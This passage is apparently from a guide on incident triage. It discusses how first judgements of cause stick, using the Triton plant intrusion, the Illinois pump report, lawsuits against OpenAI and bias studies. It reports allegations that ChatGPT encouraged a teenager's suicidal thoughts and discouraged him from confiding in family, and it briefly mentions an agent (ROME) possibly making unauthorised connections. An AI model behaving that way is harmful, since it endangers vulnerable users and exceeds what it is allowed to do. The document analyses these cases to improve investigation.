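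What the investigators examined depended on who was chosen to investigate. Schneider's laboratory tested whether the controller could perform its safety function and found that it could. Engineers asked to check a controller have little reason to read antivirus logs. Later investigators found traces elsewhere, including remote sessions from the office network to the engineers' workstations and a password-stealing tool that the plant's antivirus software had flagged.

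Schneider says it found no fault in the components. That result should have exposed the error, because a working controller doesn't explain why part of the plant shut down. Staff could have looked for a cause outside the controller, but they restarted the plant. The quiet weeks that followed could only have strengthened their belief that they had dealt with the problem.

The delay may also have made the intruders harder to remove. In August they noticed the investigation and deleted some of their tools. The plant then changed its passwords and added login codes sent by text message, but according to E&E News the intruders changed the phone numbers on file to capture the codes.

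A team can look for an attacker without announcing that there was one, and both of these cases called for that. The Illinois officials could have sent the same people to the site without telling anyone that Russians had broken the pump. A team could have searched the Saudi plant's network in June while the engineers were testing the controller.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*: misuse or defective design

Disagreements over cause can continue in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in state court that August. They allege that the GPT-4o model was defective because it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They say this happened because OpenAI chose to build a product that fosters emotional dependence and rushed its safety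 testing.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Among its defences, it attributed the harm to misuse and to unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. It said that its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade users from bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the product in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

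Much of this dispute is about a legal meaning of "misuse" that differs from the one used in triage. In product liability law, misuse broadly means using a product in a way its maker neither intended nor could reasonably foresee, and it can reduce or defeat a claim. In triage, it means deliberately using a system to harm other people, which neither side says Adam did. A responder would therefore have to consider a spontaneous failure whether or not Adam had broken the terms of use, because a breach, though it may matter in court, doesn't show whether the model responded safely.

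If an operator wrongly records such a case as misuse, it may close an account or tighten age checks without changing the model's behaviour. Other vulnerable users would then face the same risk. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Engineers can test for this fault by giving the model the same worrying message at the start of a conversation and after hundreds of exchanges, then comparing how often it responds safely.

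An operator can also make the opposite mistake and treat misuse only as a design flaw. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. A person who plans to shoot others and uses a chatbot to prepare is misusing it. If an operator made this mistake in such a case, its engineers might spend weeks adjusting the model's tone while the abuse team never looked at the user's other conversations. If the model encouraged the user, and the harm needed both his intent and that encouragement, the cause is mixed.

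Similar reports from unconnected users would be evidence of a design flaw, but lawsuits are a poor way to count them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on a single day in October 2026. The states filed separately, but they coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers, and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent observations. The user reports behind the complaints would be better evidence.

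Pleadings are also weak evidence of cause, because lawyers write them to win. A defendant commonly lists every defence that might succeed, and a plaintiff sues over the faults for which the defendant would have to pay. The dispute over Adam Raine's death does not prove that OpenAI's staff made a wrong first call, but it illustrates how much the word an operator records for the cause can matter, since the other side's lawyers may later read it.

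### Why first calls persist

People tend to interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, and their beliefs can also affect which evidence they notice. In *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance Applied to Digital Forensics* (2021), Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file. Some also received background information suggesting that the suspect was guilty or innocent. The examiners whose information suggested innocence recorded the fewest traces. Even examiners with the same background information often disagreed.

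In triage, then, the note "probably a bug" can lead an analyst to write down fewer suspicious logins. A reviewer who later reads only the analyst's notes will find little sign of an intruder and may conclude that the first call was sound. The study used an artificial case without a live intruder or a service to restore, so it does not measure how often this happens in real incidents.

Doctors who stop considering alternatives once a diagnosis seems to fit make a related error, called premature closure. Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) and found that faulty reasoning or judgement had contributed to 74 of them. Premature closure was the most common of these faults. Because they started from known errors, their figures do not show how often an early diagnosis is wrong. Reviewers who know the right answer can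 also more easily see which alternative a doctor should have considered.

The people who make a first call may have their own reasons to stick with it. An operator losing money during a shutdown has a strong reason to accept an explanation that lets it restart, such as a one-off controller failure. An operator whose own settings caused the harm may prefer to blame a hacker.

A vendor may prefer a cause outside its product, or a minor fault that it can repair quietly. In the Triton case, Schneider has said publicly that the controller's memory was lost before the company's own examination. That may be accurate, but it is also the account in which Schneider could have done the least. Victims have interests too. Someone who hopes for compensation gains more from a defect in a rich company's product than from an untraceable attacker, and a company that has leaked its customers' data may find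 it less embarrassing to blame a sophisticated intruder than to admit to a careless setting.

Responsibility for a call can also be spread so widely that nobody has to correct it. After the Illinois report was discredited, a spokeswoman for the state police, who ran the intelligence centre, said that several agencies had compiled it, including the Department of Homeland Security. The department replied that six of its offices would have had to approve the report if it had been the department's own. Zetter also found that the centre's internal review was focusing on how the report had leaked. The spokeswoman said it was up to the other agencies to investigate how the false conclusion got in. A provisional call with a named author and a list of the facts behind it makes such evasion harder.

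### Testing the remedies

The Illinois case is good evidence that a second team can correct a wrong first call. ICS-CERT reached the right answer on the intrusion within a week of hearing about it because its staff went to the site, interviewed people and collected their own records. The Triton case shows that a second team also needs usable evidence. Schneider's laboratory was in effect a second team, but by its own account it received a controller with an empty memory. It could check only whether the parts worked, and more laboratories with the same controller would have found nothing either.

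A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of two teams gets the cause wrong in 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of incidents. If the second team instead adopts the first team's answer half of the time and judges independently the other half, both are wrong in

0.20 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 12%.

The second team loses half its value in this example, though the figures are invented. It should therefore examine the original records and write down its own ranking of the explanations before it reads the first team's call. The same advice follows from Sunde and Dror's results, which show that examiners see different things in the same file and that background information affects what they record. An operator with only a few staff can ask someone who has not yet heard the first team's theory to spend an hour with the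 logs.

Laboratory evidence supports naming a rival explanation as a remedy, at least for individuals. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when told to consider how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. Telling them to be fair and unbiased helped much less. Asking staff to keep an open mind therefore probably achieves little. It is better for a manager to ask them what else could have shut down the plant if the controller is healthy.

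More elaborate versions have done less well. Intelligence services teach a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with a known probabilistic answer. Those assigned the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

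The probability tables recommended earlier resemble this method, so filling one in does not guarantee a better answer. A small operator would do well to start with one serious rival explanation and one check that could confirm it. For the Illinois pump, the rival explanation was that the contractor had logged in himself, and a phone call could confirm it. For ROME, it was that the agent had made the connections, and comparing two sets of timestamps could confirm it.

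Of the three remedies, a **scheduled review** has the weakest evidence, because its support comes from reasoning about individual cases and not from experiments. A fixed time at least prevents a call from becoming permanent because everyone is busy. But the same people reviewing the same evidence may approve their first answer again and become more confident in it. In the Triton case, a review two weeks after the restart would have found the plant running normally. It would have helped only if someone had asked why the plant had shut down when the controller had no fault.

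Certain events should therefore reopen a call, whatever the date. Alibaba's team looked again when the problem recurred, and a laboratory report of no fault should have prompted another look at the Saudi plant. Other good triggers are a second machine with the same symptom, a repair that fails to stop the behaviour, and a request to delete the preserved evidence. The person who made the first call should present the facts at the review, and somebody else should decide whether to close the case.
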